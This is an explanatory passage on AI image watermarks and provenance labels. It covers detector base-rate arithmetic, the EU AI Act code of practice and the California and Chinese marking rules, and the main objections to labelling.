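Meta runs a checker for images made by its own Muse Image models. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that the checker missed some of these images after they were cropped. Cropping is one of the most common edits on social media.

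### What a clean result means

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images, of which 400 are AI-made. Half of those come from generators that add a mark, and 90% of the marks survive. A checker would then find marks in 180 images and none in the other 820:

- 600 images that AI didn't make
- 200 from generators that add no mark
- 20 that have lost their mark

An image with no mark therefore still has a 220 in 820 chance of being AI-made, or about 27%, down from 40% before the check. The missing mark is some evidence that the image isn't AI-made, but it is far from proof.

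The general formula is:

chance that an unmarked image is AI-made = a(1 − ms) / (1 − ams)

*a* is the share of images that are AI-made, *m* is the share of those that come from generators that add a mark, and *s* is the share of marks that survive. The formula assumes that a detector never reports a mark on an unmarked image. The table keeps *a* at 40% and varies *m* and *s*.

| AI images from marking generators | Marks that survive | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
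|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 90% | 27% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |

The first row could describe a platform that deletes nearly all metadata and receives images without watermarks, so a clean result there means almost nothing. Raising watermark survival from 90% to 100% lowers the chance by only about two percentage points, whereas persuading more companies to mark their images lowers it by 16. Once a watermark survives most ordinary edits, wider adoption helps the person checking more than greater robustness does.

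A positive result is much stronger evidence. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, it would flag the 180 marked images and fewer than one of the 600 images that AI didn't make. About 99.7% of its positive results would be right, provided nobody had forged a mark. In a feed where only 1% of images were AI-made, that figure would fall to about 82%.

These numbers apply to an image picked at random. Someone planning a hoax can choose a generator that adds no mark, so failing to find one should reassure a journalist even less when the image would help somebody win an election or sell shares.

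### What the laws require

The European Union, California and China all require companies to mark AI-generated images, but they differ on who has to tell the viewer.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Providers must add one | Providers with more than a million monthly users must add one | Providers must add one to the metadata |
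| Visible label | Organisations must label deepfakes they publish | Providers must offer one as an option | Providers must add one if the content could mislead the public |
| Platforms | The code of practice encourages them to keep metadata | From 2027, large ones must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | They must look for marks and label posts |

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use those systems, to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission defines deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The rules are lighter for artistic and satirical works.

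The duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add marks. That extension has ended, and it never applied to deployers, who have had to label deepfakes since August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

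The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that publishes a fake video of an actor has to label it, but the Act doesn't require a label from a teenager who posts one for fun. The provider's hidden mark may then be the only sign that the video is AI-generated. Other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply to the teenager.

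The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply. The Commission plans to review it at least every two years. Providers that sign agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of the metadata. Signatories must also keep existing metadata marks where they can when someone uses their AI to edit a marked file, and they generally have to provide a free way to detect their own marks.

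A fact-checker may now have to try each company's detector separately, which is slow and adds more false positives with each detector. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One option is to put a public marker in the image that shows which detector to use.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers, but not xAI or Midjourney. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate.

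The July amendment also affects filters and monitoring. Since 2 December it has banned supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists prompt guardrails, content filtering and abuse detection as examples. A service like Grok could therefore break the law by having inadequate safeguards, even if nobody designed it to undress people.

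#### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation, and the item. Providers must also let users add a visible disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately.

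A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users what they find. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to record a picture's origin. This would let photographers provide evidence of where a picture came from, instead of relying on the absence of an AI mark.

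China's rules require the most of platforms. If a platform finds a hidden mark in a file's metadata, it must label the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the label must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected. The last two rules cover some files that have lost their marks, but genuine pictures can be labelled as suspected if the detection software makes a mistake.

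Users in China can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, then keep a log of the request for at least six months. The rules also ban people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the marks.

### Objections to labelling

Google signed the European code but objected to parts of the approach. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) argued that more regulation could conflict with Europe's aim of simplifying its rules while the technology is still developing, and that too many overlapping labels would confuse people. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta made a similar complaint when it signed.

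If half the pictures in a feed carry the same label, people may stop noticing it on the pictures where it matters. This concern applies more to visible labels than to hidden marks, which viewers don't notice. It also applies more to China's rule, which is broader than the EU's. The EU requires labels only on images that are deepfakes, and the Commission offers a common icon.

The objection that the technology is unsettled is stronger. The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and IPTC notes that no current method meets all four requirements. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) backs the code but calls provenance a "nascent field" in which metadata disappears and watermarks degrade. The EU requires companies to meet the standard only as far as is technically feasible. This avoids demanding the impossible, but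 it also lets a company with a weak watermark argue that it did its best.

A different objection is that labels miss the people who cause the most harm. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the watermark. The EU requires providers of finished systems to mark their output, but the code only encourages model developers to add marks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) adds that if someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it, it's unclear whether the provider or the platform would be liable. Supporters can reply that marking everyone else's images leaves fewer for investigators to examine by other means.

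Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false ones that didn't. The experiment didn't test AI images, but viewers could easily make the same mistake with them. Google and OpenAI explain on their checking pages that a clean result proves little, but social networks don't show that warning beside unlabelled pictures.

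Signing genuine photographs would help with this, but it could favour newspapers with new cameras over people with old phones. If readers came to expect a signature, they might dismiss a witness's video of a police beating because it lacked one. A signed record could also reveal a photographer's name or location. C2PA lets people leave out their identity, and under the European code, providers should keep privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata unless they're strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

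A label can also make AI's role in an image seem larger than it was. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had labelled real photographs "Made with AI" after they had used editing software for small changes. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less likely to suggest that a photographer had faked a picture but also gave viewers less information about whether the event had happened.
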